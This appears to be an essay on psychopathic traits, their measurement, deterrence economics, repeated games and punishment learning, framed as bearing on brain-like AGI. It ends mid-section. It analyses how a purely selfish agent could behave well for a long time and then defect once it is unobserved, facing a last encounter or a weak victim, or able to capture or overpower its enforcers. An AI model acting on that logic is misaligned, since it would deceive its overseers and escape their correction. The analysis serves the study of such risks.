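# Rule-following without empathy: prudence, reputation and fear of punishment in psychopathy and in brain-like AGI

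## What psychopathic traits are and how they are measured

Psychopathy is a pattern of personality traits: callousness, lack of guilt, manipulativeness, boldness and poor self-control. People have these traits to differing degrees. Strong psychopathic traits are far more common among prisoners than in the general population, and much of the research has taken place in prisons and secure hospitals. Yet some people with strong traits have no criminal record, hold down jobs and follow most rules, apparently without much concern for the people the rules protect. One explanation is prudential rule-following, in which a person follows a rule because breaking it would probably leave them worse off.

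Suppose two cashiers never steal from the till, one because she would feel bad for the shop's owner and the other because he might be caught on camera. They behave identically while the camera works, so even years of honest service wouldn't show which cashier has which motive. Their behaviour would differ only once stealing became safe, for example if the camera broke and both of them knew it. Anyone who relies on an agent's good behaviour needs to know the motive behind it. The same would apply to a brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns and plans by methods like those of the human brain.

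### Four reasons for keeping a rule

An honest cashier could have any of four reasons not to steal, or several at once. The first is empathy for the owner, whom theft would hurt. The second is an internalised norm that stealing is wrong or against the rules, which is reason enough even if nobody would lose by it. The third is the wish for a good reputation, since colleagues and future employers might hear of a theft. The fourth is fear of punishment, in this case dismissal, a fine or prison.

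Punishment and damage to reputation both depend on somebody finding out, so prudence covers both. But concern for reputation is prudential only when a person wants the reputation for its benefits. Most people mind being thought badly of even by strangers they will never meet again, and that is a feeling about other people rather than a calculation.

Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, classify the motives for following rules slightly differently. They count reputation as an incentive, alongside punishment, and treat social expectations (what people think others do and approve of) as a separate motive. Their experiments show how to separate these motives. Participants started with 20 units of money and lost one unit a second as they moved a circle across a screen, first to a red traffic light and then to a finishing line. The stated rule was to wait for green.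 Waiting cost about half the money, jumping the light harmed nobody, and each participant played alone and anonymously. Between 55 and 70% waited anyway, depending on the version.

The researchers then added reasons to wait, one at a time, with different participants in each version. With nothing added, 55% waited. When jumping the light cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross, 61% waited. Adding a 10% chance of losing all earnings for a violation brought the figure to 62%, and raising that chance to 90% brought it to 78%. If all participants had cared only about the expected money, none would have waited in the first three versions and all would have waited in the last. The group results were far from this pattern, though some individuals may have cared only about the money.

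Proneness to shame and patience were both associated with waiting in the basic version. The link with shame fits the idea of an internalised norm. Patience has nothing to do with why a person would want to keep a rule, but some people break rules that it is in their own interest to keep because they cannot wait. Psychopathic traits include both coldness, which would leave prudence as the main restraint, and impulsiveness, which would undermine that prudence.

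### Traits that come in degrees

Most evidence suggests that psychopathic traits vary by degree. *A Bayesian Account of Psychopathy* draws on studies using both clinicians' ratings and questionnaires, and concludes that the traits lie on a continuum with normal personality, so "a psychopath" is technically a misnomer. Estimates of how many people have the disorder therefore depend on a cutoff that researchers choose. *Psychopathy* (2021), a medical overview, gives figures of about 1% of the general population and up to 25% of prisoners.

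Psychopathy is distinct from criminality. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose account from the 1940s still shapes the field, emphasized a lack of remorse, shallow emotion and an outward appearance of normality. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) reports his view that a person can be a psychopath without being a criminal, or the reverse.

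Psychopathy is easily confused with antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis in the DSM, the American manual of mental disorders, that is based mostly on behaviour such as lawbreaking, deceit, recklessness and aggression. *Cultivating conscience* reports that prison studies have found the disorder in 47% of men. Psychopathy is much rarer by the usual test; Sanz-García and colleagues cite a rate of 15.7% in a large sample of North American male prisoners. Among the inmates studied in *Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD) among longer-term prison inmates*, all but one had antisocial personality disorder, but only about a tenth had psychopathy.

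The diagnosis also depends heavily on contact with the police. When Schnittker, Larimore and Lee (2020), in *Neither mad nor bad?*, removed the one symptom of its seven that an arrest record satisfies, the prevalence of the diagnosis fell by more than half, even among former prisoners. So the diagnosis is a poor guide to motive and is likely to miss callous people who have stayed out of trouble. *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem* confirms that a small minority of people with psychopathic traits do not meet its criteria.

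### The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised

The standard instrument in prisons is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R, which the psychologist Robert Hare published in 1991. A trained rater interviews the person, reads their files and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2, for a total between 0 and 40. The usual cut-off for psychopathy is 30, although European researchers often use 25.

Eighteen of the items fall into two factors, which Testori (2019) describes in *Cooperation and psychopathy*. Factor 1 has eight interpersonal and emotional items, such as superficial charm, manipulativeness, lack of remorse and lack of empathy. Factor 2 has ten items on lifestyle and antisocial conduct, including impulsivity, irresponsibility, juvenile delinquency and breaches of conditional release. The other two items, on promiscuity and on many short marriages, belong to neither factor.

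Factor 1 can add at most 16 points, and the two items that belong to neither factor can add 4, so reaching the cut-off of 30 takes at least 10 points from Factor 2. A person with no empathy or guilt but excellent self-control, the kind of person for whom prudence would work best, could have every Factor 1 trait in full, score 16, and not count as high in psychopathy.

The PCL-R's great strength is that the rater can check the person's story against the record, which is especially useful with people who lie well. Agreement between raters is good in research but varies in real cases, where *Predicting Institutional Violence* reports a range from 0.45, which is poor, to 0.92, where 1 would be perfect. Several items refer directly to crime, so the checklist works poorly for people without a criminal record, and critics say that using the score to explain crime is circular.

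### Questionnaires

Outside prison there are usually no files to read, and researchers mostly rely on what people report about themselves.

The Psychopathic Personality Inventory, which has 154 statements in its revised version, is meant for people outside the justice system. Its three factors are fearless dominance (social influence, lack of anxiety, immunity to stress), self-centred impulsivity and coldheartedness. Researchers need the separate factor scores to distinguish calm from callousness, because much of a high total may come from confidence and steady nerves, which don't indicate a lack of conscience.

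The Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale is shorter and is often used in experiments with money. It has 26 statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), for a total of 26 to 104. Sixteen statements cover primary psychopathy (selfishness, callousness and manipulation), and ten cover secondary psychopathy (an impulsive and volatile way of living). One primary statement, quoted in *Biased Symptom Reporting and Antisocial Behaviour in Forensic Samples*, comes close to describing prudential rule-following: "I feel justified in doing anything I can get away with to succeed". None of the statements is directly about crimes, so the scale avoids the circularity of the PCL-R, but it records what people say they approve of, which they may never have acted on.

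The Triarchic Psychopathy Measure has separate scales for boldness (fearless assertiveness), meanness (callous exploitation of others) and disinhibition (weak impulse control). It is the natural choice for studying which trait goes with which conduct. Some researchers use its total score, but this is hard to interpret because the measure's designers did not see the three traits as parts of one underlying psychopathy.

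Dark triad questionnaires measure psychopathy together with narcissism, a grandiose sense of self-importance, and Machiavellianism, which is cynical and strategic manipulation. The Short Dark Triad has only nine statements for each trait, and the Dirty Dozen has four. These short questionnaires can roughly sort a large online sample, but they can't show whether a given person is callous, reckless or both. The three traits also overlap so much that researchers can easily mistake an effect of one for an effect of another.

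### How far the instruments agree

Studies of these traits report most of their results as correlations, odds ratios or standardised mean differences. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measures rise and fall together, where 0 means no such tendency. An odds ratio is the odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference. A standardised mean difference is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups.

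The instruments agree rather poorly with one another. *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* (Eisenbarth, Carrington and colleagues, 2025) cites correlations of 0.29 to 0.44 between questionnaire totals and PCL-R totals. Correlations between different questionnaires range from 0.19 to 0.79. Agreement is tolerable on impulsive and antisocial traits but close to absent on Factor 1, where some studies found that self-reports and clinical ratings share less than 3% of their variation, equivalent to a correlation below about 0.17. The instruments agree least on callousness, the trait that matters most in the case of the two cashiers.

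Some of this is due to dishonesty. People with psychopathic traits have proved better than others at faking their questionnaire scores when they want to make a good impression. Some is probably due to poor self-knowledge, and some to the designers' different ideas of psychopathy.

Eisenbarth and colleagues also pooled eight studies that had used a clinical rating, a questionnaire and tasks on emotion, such as recognising or regulating it. Neither the ratings nor the questionnaire scores were associated with performance on the tasks. This is a reason not to treat a high score as a direct measure of someone's capacity for emotion, though a null result from only eight studies hardly shows that callous people feel what others feel.

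### "High" among students and "high" in prison

Balbuena, Kolla and Logan (2026), in *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation*, gave the Levenson scale to 448 male undergraduates and drew their "high psychopathy" players from the top quarter. Those players averaged 65.7 points, just above the scale's midpoint of 65, so the typical "high" student fell about midway between disagreeing and agreeing with the callous and impulsive answers. The "low" players averaged 45. The study therefore compared students who firmly reject such attitudes with students who are lukewarm about them. By contrast, a man who scores 30 on the PCL-R outscores more than four fifths of the North American male prisoners in the sample that Sanz-García and colleagues cite.

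Prevalence figures can hide this. Sanz-García and colleagues put psychopathy at 8.1% among students and 1.9% in community samples, but it is unlikely that psychopathy is really four times as common among students. None of the student studies defined psychopathy by a PCL-R score. Two of them counted anyone who gave the callous answer to at least half of Levenson's primary statements. Across all the general-population samples, prevalence was 1.2% with the PCL-R and its variants and 5.4% with other instruments, although the type of instrument and the type of sample are too closely correlated to separate their effects cleanly.

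Roy, Mezhenska and colleagues (2025), in *Validating a Four-Factor Model of Psychopathic Personality from the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure*, compared 1,064 people from an online work platform with 159 British male prisoners, whose offences included murder, rape and robbery. Total scores did not distinguish the two groups. The online workers scored higher on boldness and meanness, and the prisoners scored higher only on disinhibition. The same answers probably mean different things in the two groups, since it seems much less likely that online workers are meaner than men convicted of serious violence. Prisoners may have little insight into their own coldness, and they may also be careful about what they write down. Balafoutas, García-Gallego and colleagues (2021), in *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates*, had the impression that their volunteers doubted the researchers'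 independence from the prison authorities. Within the British prison sample, the triarchic total was higher among men with raised PCL-R scores, so questionnaires can rank people within one group even where comparisons between groups fail.

A null result among "high" students is therefore weak evidence about people with severe traits. Findings from prisoners above the cut-off are limited in a different way, because these prisoners are fairly impulsive and any prudence they had has failed at least once to keep them out of prison. Neither group represents cold but careful rule-followers well, because such people are too controlled to reach 30 on the PCL-R and probably too rare to make up the top quarter of a psychology class.

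## Working out when following a rule pays

Take an agent with no guilt and no concern for anyone else, but with enough self-control to think before acting. It breaks a rule when the gain is larger than the expected loss, which is the chance of detection multiplied by everything that detection would cost:

gain > chance of detection × (sanction + lost reputation)

The standard version of this calculation comes from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an economics essay first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people commit an offence when its expected utility (the value to them of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability) exceeds what they could get by spending their time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everybody else and differ only in what they stand to gain or lose.

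Suppose a bookkeeper could take 1,000 from an employer, with a 5% chance of detection and a fine of 10,000. The expected loss is 5% of 10,000, or 500, so theft pays. Now suppose that detection would also cost the bookkeeper 15,000 in future earnings, because employers won't hire a known thief as a bookkeeper. The total loss if caught rises to 25,000 and the expected loss to 1,250, so theft no longer pays. But those losses might take a year or two to arrive, and an impatient bookkeeper might count them at only half their value. The expected loss then falls to 625, and theft pays again.

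The break-even chance of detection is 10% with the fine alone, 4% once reputation counts too, and 8% for the impatient bookkeeper. Making a caught thief return the money makes little difference, since it only lowers the average gain from 1,000 to 950.

The reputational loss in this example is made up, but in real cases it can be much larger than the official penalty. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2011), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied the share prices of firms that British financial regulators had fined and found that the reputational loss was on average almost nine times the fine. The ratio for an individual bookkeeper could be quite different, but a calculation that included only the fines would have badly understated what these firms stood to lose.

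The decision depends on the agent's own estimate of the chance of detection, which may be wrong. Becker's approach doesn't require perfect knowledge or fast calculation. A prudent person might adopt a rough policy of never stealing at work, because judging each case is tiresome and mistakes can have serious consequences. They could stay honest for some time after the camera broke, and would look conscientious to anyone who checked only once.

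### Certainty, severity and delay

A 5% chance of losing 25,000 and a 50% chance of losing 2,500 have the same expected loss, 1,250, so an agent that cares only about averages would treat them alike. The rare, heavy penalty would do more to deter someone who dislikes risk, and the frequent, light one would do more to deter someone who likes it. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. If they are right, the model implies that offenders on the whole like risk.

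Impatience could produce the same pattern without any taste for risk. Becker measured a prison sentence by the discounted sum of the earnings and freedom lost in each year, so later years count for less. Someone who values each year at 90% of the year before would find a twenty-year sentence only about 35% worse than a ten-year one. At 70%, it would be about 3% worse. Longer sentences would therefore add almost no deterrence for a very impatient person, though quicker or more certain punishment still might.

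### Repeated dealings with one partner

Often no official punishes a betrayal, and the only cost is that the other person stops cooperating. Economists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. In the version that Balbuena and colleagues gave their students, the payoffs are:

- 2.5 each if both cooperate
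- 1 each if both defect
- 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects

Defecting earns a player 5 instead of 2.5 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. In a one-shot game, two selfish players therefore both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2.5 each by cooperating.

Repetition can change this. Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever, a strategy whose use in the theory goes back to Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*. Let w be the weight that a player puts on the next round compared with the present one. Then the two options are worth:

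- cooperating throughout: 2.5 + 2.5w + 2.5w² + … = 2.5/(1 − w)
- defecting from now on: 5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1 − w)

Cooperation is at least as good when 2.5/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w). Multiplying both sides by (1 − w) gives 2.5 ≥ 5 − 4w, and therefore

w ≥ (5 − 2.5)/(5 − 1) = 0.625

With w at 0.5, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting 6. With w at 0.75, cooperating is worth 10 and defecting only 8.

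The weight w is the chance of another round multiplied by the player's patience, meaning how much they value that round relative to the present one. If another round is 80% likely and the player values it at 75% of the present one, w is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the player does better by defecting. Cooperation would have been the better choice if w had been either 0.8 or 0.75. So a selfish player who is patient might cooperate in a relationship where an impatient one would defect.

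The threshold also assumes that the partner never forgives. Axelrod (1992), in *Citation Classic Commentary*, looked back on computer tournaments and mathematical work from the early 1980s, which showed that reciprocity can be stable among egoists if the "shadow of the future" is long enough. The winning strategy, tit-for-tat, starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. With the payoffs used here, though, tit-for-tat is too forgiving to keep a selfish partner cooperating. A partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. This averages 2.5 a round, the same as steady cooperation, but the 5 comes first, so any partner with w below 1 would prefer to alternate.

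Players also usually can't be sure that the partner will cooperate at all. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) describes a stricter test, in which the partner is equally likely to be a never-forgiving cooperator or someone who always defects. For these payoffs, the threshold for w rises from 0.625 to 0.70. If w is 0.65, a player should cooperate only if at least 78% sure that the partner is a cooperator. If w is 0.8, being 22% sure is enough.

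Dal Bó and Fréchette also pooled 15 papers with 2,415 participants to see whether people behave this way. In people's first repeated game, 34% cooperated in the opening round when the weight on the future was too low to sustain cooperation, and 51% when it was high enough. By the seventh game, the figures were 14% and 49%. People apparently learned to stop cooperating where it didn't benefit them. But about half still defected where cooperation could have benefited them, so meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but not likely. Mutual defection is always stable too, because nobody gains by being the only one to cooperate.

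### Why a known last round matters

Suppose both players know that the game will end after ten rounds. A selfish player defects in round ten because there are no later rounds to consider. Both players can foresee this, so good behaviour in round nine cannot earn cooperation in round ten, and they defect in round nine as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, holds however patient the players are. An uncertain ending avoids the problem because the players have no known last round from which to reason backwards.

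The argument requires each player to be certain that the other is selfish, and certain that the other knows this, and so on. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a selfish player has a reputation worth keeping if the other player thinks there is a small chance that they always play tit-for-tat. One unprovoked defection would reveal that the player is selfish, and both would defect from then on, so with many rounds left the selfish player does better to keep acting like a tit-for-tat player. The number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that doesn't grow with the length of the game. The partner might even recognise the pretence and play along, since both benefit from it.

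So a purely selfish agent could behave perfectly for hundreds of rounds and defect only near the end. This is another reason not to treat a long record of good behavior as evidence of a conscience.

Real players fall somewhere between the two theories. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games with a random ending to games of known length and found that the prospect of future rounds significantly reduced opportunism. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that cooperation in games of known length drops close to zero in the last round. But players do cooperate in early rounds. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) found that this early cooperation varied with the parameters of the game, which it wouldn't if everyone reasoned back from the end.

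Experience doesn't necessarily close the gap. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. The first defection came earlier and earlier for about a week, then stopped shifting, and roughly 40% of the players behaved as "resilient cooperators". With that many cooperators, even a selfish player has good reason to delay defecting.

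### What should change a selfish agent's conduct

The two models make similar predictions about when a well-behaved but selfish agent will stop behaving well.

- **Anonymity.** Theft pays the patient bookkeeper once the chance of detection falls below 4%. In a repeated game, a partner who can't tell who defected can't retaliate against the right person. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of models of large populations, likewise stresses that cooperation depends on what information people have.
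- **A last encounter.** The weight on the next round falls to zero, so defection pays. A bookkeeper on the point of retiring has no future earnings to lose, and the expected loss drops from 1,250 back to 500. The effect should be weaker if other people would hear about the betrayal and the agent still has to deal with them.
- **A weak victim.** Someone who can't complain, retaliate or leave imposes no cost. If the partner has to go on cooperating whatever happens, defection brings 5 every round and no amount of patience makes cooperation worthwhile. Armour and colleagues found something similar among firms. Reputational losses followed only when the misconduct hurt people who traded with the firm, such as customers and investors. Fines for harming third parties had, if anything, a slightly positive effect on the share price.
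- **A captured enforcer.** If the bookkeeper can bribe or intimidate whoever imposes the fine, only the reputational loss remains. Its expected value is 5% of 15,000, or 750, so theft pays. An agent strong enough to overpower its enforcers would have still less to fear.
- **Impatience.** An agent that heavily discounts the future will break rules even when detection is likely, provided that the gain comes now and the penalty comes later. Making the penalty faster should help more than making it larger.

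These effects should also be reversible. A selfish bookkeeper who started stealing when the camera broke should stop once it works again, even though their motives haven't changed.

### What to expect from someone who has internalised the norm

Guilt works differently from a fine because a person feels it whether or not anyone finds out. In the formula it therefore stands outside the chance of detection:

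gain > guilt + chance of detection × (sanction + lost reputation)

If the bookkeeper would feel bad enough about stealing to outweigh a gain of 1,200, a gain of 1,000 is never worth it, even with no camera, no future employers and no fine. The rival prediction is that anonymity, last encounters, weak victims and captured enforcers should make little difference to whether such a person steals. Empathy might even make a weak victim safer, because stealing from them would do more harm.

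Guilt has limits too, since the same bookkeeper might take 5,000 if there were no chance of detection. Honesty over small sums therefore doesn't guarantee honesty over large ones. Most people probably have mixed motives. In the traffic-light experiments of Gächter and colleagues, the majority waited without any threat, and more waited when a penalty was likely. If conduct gets worse when monitoring weakens, prudence was part of the reason people followed the rule, but it is more informative to measure how many still follow it when they believe nobody can catch them.

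Becker's framework can include conscience, because it counts "psychic" as well as monetary income from an offence and recognises that education can make people more law-abiding. This makes it realistic but also hard to refute, since hidden feelings such as guilt could explain any honest act. Its predictions about a selfish agent are testable only if we assume that nothing deters the agent except what other people might do in response.

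Guilt changes the prisoner's dilemma as well. If betraying a cooperative partner feels bad enough to cancel more than 2.5 of the 5 it brings, the player would rather cooperate, even in the last round. But against a partner who defects, cooperating still brings 0 and defecting 1. Kreps and colleagues point out that when both players enjoy cooperating with each other in this way, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. A decent person who expects betrayal may therefore defect, so a single last-round defection is weak evidence of selfishness unless one knows what the player expected.

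Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment by Dreber and colleagues that separates the motives better. People who gave away more money in a dictator game, in which one player decides how much to give another, also cooperated more in repeated games where self-interest couldn't sustain cooperation. Where it could, they cooperated about as much as less generous people did.

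## Checking whether the threat of punishment has an effect

A bookkeeper who is honest out of prudence stays honest only if the prospect of a fine or dismissal influences their decisions. That prospect matters more for people without empathy or guilt, because little else restrains them. Yet psychopaths have long had a reputation for not responding to punishment. The Conversation's *Why violent psychopaths don't get punishment* quotes Cleckley's view that the psychopath's bad judgement is "not particularly modified by experience, however chastening his experiences may be".

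If that were true of everyone with strong psychopathic traits, prudence couldn't explain why some of them keep the law. But Cleckley described patients, and people who had learned to stay out of trouble were less likely to become patients. Experiments allow a fairer comparison, because everyone in them faces the same punishment.

### Learning when to hold back

The psychologist David Lykken published the first well-known experiment in 1957. According to *SPR Award, 1998*, a citation Don Fowles wrote for the Society for Psychophysiological Research, Lykken built a "mental maze" from parts of a pinball machine. At each of 20 steps, participants had four options. One took them to the next step, and the other three were mistakes, one of which also gave an electric shock. The maze therefore tested separately whether people learned the route and whether they learned which mistakes gave a shock.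 Someone indifferent to the shock would get it on about a third of their mistakes.

The psychopathic participants learned the route as quickly as the controls but were worse at avoiding the shock. In another part of the study, they sweated less than the controls after a signal that a shock was coming.

Psychologists call this kind of learning passive avoidance, because the person avoids punishment by not doing something. Most later experiments have used a simpler task. In the version that Arnett, Howland and colleagues (1993), in *Autonomic Responsivity During Passive Avoidance in Incarcerated Psychopaths*, gave to prisoners, it went like this:

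1. The player starts with a dollar in poker chips, each worth 10 cents.
2. A three-digit number appears on a screen, and the player has three seconds in which to press a button or leave it alone.
3. Four of the eight numbers are good, and pressing the button for one of them earns a chip. The other four are bad, and pressing for one of them loses a chip. Not pressing has no effect on the chips.
4. Nothing about the numbers shows which are good, so the player has to find out by trial and error. Each number comes up eight times, which makes 64 trials.

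Pressing for a bad number is a passive avoidance error. A player who always presses or never presses finishes with the dollar they started with, so all the profit comes from learning which numbers to press for. A player who knew in advance which numbers were good would finish with $4.20.

Newman and Kosson (1986), in *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders*, gave 60 prisoners a task of this type under two conditions. In one, players could win or lose money, and in the other they could only lose it, so their only aim was to avoid punishment. Psychopathic prisoners made more passive avoidance errors than the others when they could win money, but did as well as the others when they could only lose it.

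So these men could learn from punishment. But crime resembles the condition in which they did badly, since people steal to gain something.

The type of punishment seems to matter too. Arnett and colleagues describe a 1970 experiment by Schmauk, who used a version of Lykken's maze in which the punishment was a shock, the experimenter saying "wrong", or the loss of money. Psychopathic prisoners with low anxiety did worse than controls when the punishment was a shock or a rebuke. When they stood to lose money, they did about as well as controls, and their skin responses before a risky choice were no weaker. However, Schmauk's controls were not prisoners, and he identified the psychopathic men with a questionnaire that is poor at detecting psychopathy. The result is still suggestive, because a fine is closer than a stranger's disapproval to what a prudent person is supposed to fear.

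Prudence also requires people to tell large penalties from small ones. Blair et al. (2006) asked participants to choose between objects that carried different amounts of reward or different amounts of punishment. People with psychopathy did worse than the comparison group at both kinds of choice, especially when choosing between punishments. But the size of the difference between the two objects affected both groups to a similar degree, so the psychopathic group was still sensitive to how much was at stake. An earlier experiment by Blair's group (2004) also found that psychopathic prisoners made more passive avoidance errors, meaning they responded more often to stimuli that brought punishment.

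### Where the deficit fails to appear

Arnett and colleagues gave their task to 31 inmates who scored at least 30 on the PCL-R and 32 who scored 22 or less. The two groups learned to avoid the bad numbers equally well. The researchers did not consider this a failed replication of Newman and Kosson, because their task was slower. They left 8 to 14 seconds between trials to record heart rate and sweating. Earlier work had found that even an enforced 5-second pause eliminated impulsive responding in psychopathic prisoners, so the longer gaps may have given the psychopathic inmates time to take in what had happened.

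After losing a chip, the psychopathic men had slightly lower heart rates and fewer skin responses than the controls. Both differences were only marginally significant, and the team had predicted a higher heart rate, so the differences could be due to chance. If they are real, someone can react less to a loss and still learn to avoid it, which is how prudence without much fear would look.

Other results are mixed:

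- De Brito, Viding and colleagues (2013), in *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders*, used a procedure from Blair's group with 17 psychopathic violent offenders, 28 violent offenders who had only antisocial personality disorder, and 21 men who had not offended. The difference between the groups just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), and the size of the punishment had no effect.
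- Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2019), in *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy*, tested 43 students in one experiment and 55 in another. High scorers performed as well as low scorers. A mathematical model of their choices did suggest that, when they stood to lose, high scorers updated their expectations more slowly after outcomes that were better than expected.
- Epstein, Poythress and Brandon, in *The Self-Report Psychopathy Scale and Passive Avoidance Learning*, found that offenders with higher questionnaire scores made more passive avoidance errors, but differences in intelligence confounded the link.

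The null result among students is not very informative, for the reasons that apply to "high" students generally. The doubt about intelligence is more serious, because it suggests that part of the apparent deficit may be unrelated to punishment. A general difficulty in stopping oneself probably also explains a small part of the deficit. *Psychopathy and response inhibition*, which pools 17 studies, reports a correlation of only −0.14 between psychopathy and the ability to hold back a response.

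### What happens in the brain

Gregory, Blair and colleagues (2015), in *Punishment and psychopathy*, scanned the brains of 50 men. Twelve were violent offenders with antisocial personality disorder and psychopathy, 20 were violent offenders with the disorder but not psychopathy, and 18 had not offended. On each trial, a man chose one of two pictures and won or lost 100 points. After 20 or 25 trials with a pair, the winning picture became the losing one, so he had to switch to the other picture. In the harder version, the feedback was misleading a fifth of the time, so a single loss didn't prove that the winning picture had changed.

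All three groups made similar proportions of errors before and after the switch, but their brain activity differed. In the psychopathic group, the posterior cingulate cortex and the anterior insula, two regions involved in tracking the value of outcomes, were more active after punished errors than after rewarded choices, whereas in the other offenders they were less active. Gregory and colleagues concluded that psychopathic men notice punishment and use it to change their behavior, but process it unusually.

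The equal error rates are limited evidence because this version of the task was deliberately easy, so that differences in performance wouldn't distort the scans. On harder versions outside the scanner, psychopathic men have adapted less well. The study included only twelve psychopathic men, and the comparison can't separate a reaction to how bad an outcome was from a reaction to how surprising it was. These men averaged 9.6 on Factor 1 of the PCL-R and 15.8 on Factor 2, so they were probably more impulsive than the cold, careful person for whom prudence would work best.

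A smaller scanning study, *Psychopathic tendency in violent offenders is associated with reduced aversive Pavlovian inhibition*, tested whether signals of something unpleasant make people hold back. It compared 15 violent offenders with 18 controls. The signals inhibited action less in people with stronger psychopathic tendencies, yet the amygdala, a region involved in fear, reacted more strongly to the signals in these people. This doesn't fit well with the idea that they fail to register the threat.

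### What the pooled studies add

*Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy* (2019) combines twelve studies of male offenders (1,112 participants) that measured bodily responses to threat. Weak responses were associated with Factor 1, the interpersonal and emotional traits, but not with Factor 2 or the total score.

The pooled result suggests that cold, controlled people respond weakly to threats, at least in sweating, startle and similar responses. This is a problem for the prudential explanation, which would be easier to defend if only impulsive people responded weakly and threats readily deterred the cold and controlled. But a weak bodily response doesn't necessarily lead to careless conduct, and it may not have done so for the inmates in Arnett's slow task.

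Researchers in Amsterdam and Nijmegen argued in a *Psychological Bulletin* review that psychopathic people can feel fear but have more trouble detecting threats and responding to them, according to IBTimes UK. The pooled null result of Eisenbarth and colleagues on emotion tasks is weak evidence about whether the threat of punishment has an effect, because only one of their eight studies used fear conditioning and only two used tasks in which people had to restrain themselves or weigh risks.

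### Three explanations and what they imply for sanctions

Researchers disagree about why psychopathic people sometimes learn poorly from punishment. The answer matters when deciding whether to make a sanction more certain, faster or more severe.

Lykken thought that psychopathic people feel too little fear in advance. This fits the finding, described in *Psychopathy-related traits and the use of reward and social information*, that poor passive avoidance is mostly confined to psychopathic people with low anxiety. Someone who feels little fear can still know that they are likely to be caught, so making punishment more certain could deter them whenever they stop to think. Making it more frightening would add less deterrence than it does for other people, because they feel less fear.

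Faster punishment might also help. In an early experiment, Hare told participants that they would get a shock when the number 8 appeared, and then showed them the numbers from 1 to 12 in order. Ten people with high scores on a questionnaire scale related to psychopathy became tense later, more slowly and to a lesser degree than ten with low scores, who became tense early in the count. If a shock a few seconds away has so little effect on high scorers, a trial next year may have almost none, although waiting for a trial is very different from a laboratory countdown.

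Newman and his colleagues think psychopathic people mind punishment as much as anyone but don't attend to it while pursuing something else. Most people stop after an unexpected punishment to work out what went wrong, but psychopathic people press on, often with more energy. This account would explain why Newman and Kosson found a deficit only when there was money to win, and perhaps why Arnett's long pauses removed it.

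If attention is the problem, adding five years to a prison sentence won't deter the offender, because he isn't thinking about prison. Even a fast punishment may fail if it doesn't make him stop. A visible guard or a compulsory delay before a large bank transfer should do more. Smith and Lilienfeld (2015), in *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy*, pooled 94 samples with 7,340 participants and found a correlation of 0.20 between psychopathy and the difficulties this account predicts. They also found signs that unfavourable results had gone unpublished, and concluded that the account is unlikely to explain psychopathy as a whole. Defenders of the account dispute this reading of the evidence.

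Another possibility is that these people's fear and attention are normal, but they find punishment less unpleasant. Suppose that everything the bookkeeper would lose by being caught feels half as bad to him as it would to somebody else. Like the impatient bookkeeper, he would come out ahead by stealing. In this case severity works as it does in Becker's model. Doubling either the penalty or the chance of detection would make up for the difference, and a penalty he minds more might do so too.

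An experiment by Dimana Atanassova and colleagues, described in *Psychopathic traits linked to distinct cognitive disruptions in learning* (Dolan, 2025), gives this last idea some support. In it, 108 adults from the general population chose repeatedly among several options. The outcomes involved either money or a mix of personally chosen rewards and painful shocks. More callous people learned less from the shocks but more from the personal rewards. More manipulative people learned well from the shocks but less from the rewards. People with more antisocial traits expected the rules to keep changing, so any single punishment told them less about what would happen next. Erratic enforcement would presumably reinforce that expectation.

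People who fail to avoid punishment aren't necessarily indifferent to it. In *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, a large sample of ordinary people played a computer game in which some of their actions led to losses. Those who kept incurring losses disliked them as much as everyone else did. They hadn't worked out which of their actions caused the losses. The study wasn't about psychopathy, but people like this would need a penalty that clearly and reliably follows the act, and a heavier one wouldn't help.

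A reliable and visible penalty should help whichever of these explanations is right, but a harsher penalty clearly helps only if the problem is that punishment isn't unpleasant enough.

### Asking people about the risk of getting caught

In these experiments a mistake cost a few cents, some points or a brief pain. Criminologists can study larger stakes by asking people how likely they think they are to be caught and whether they have broken the law. Wikström, Tseloni and Karlis (2011) put the central question in a title, *Do people comply with the law because they fear getting caught?*

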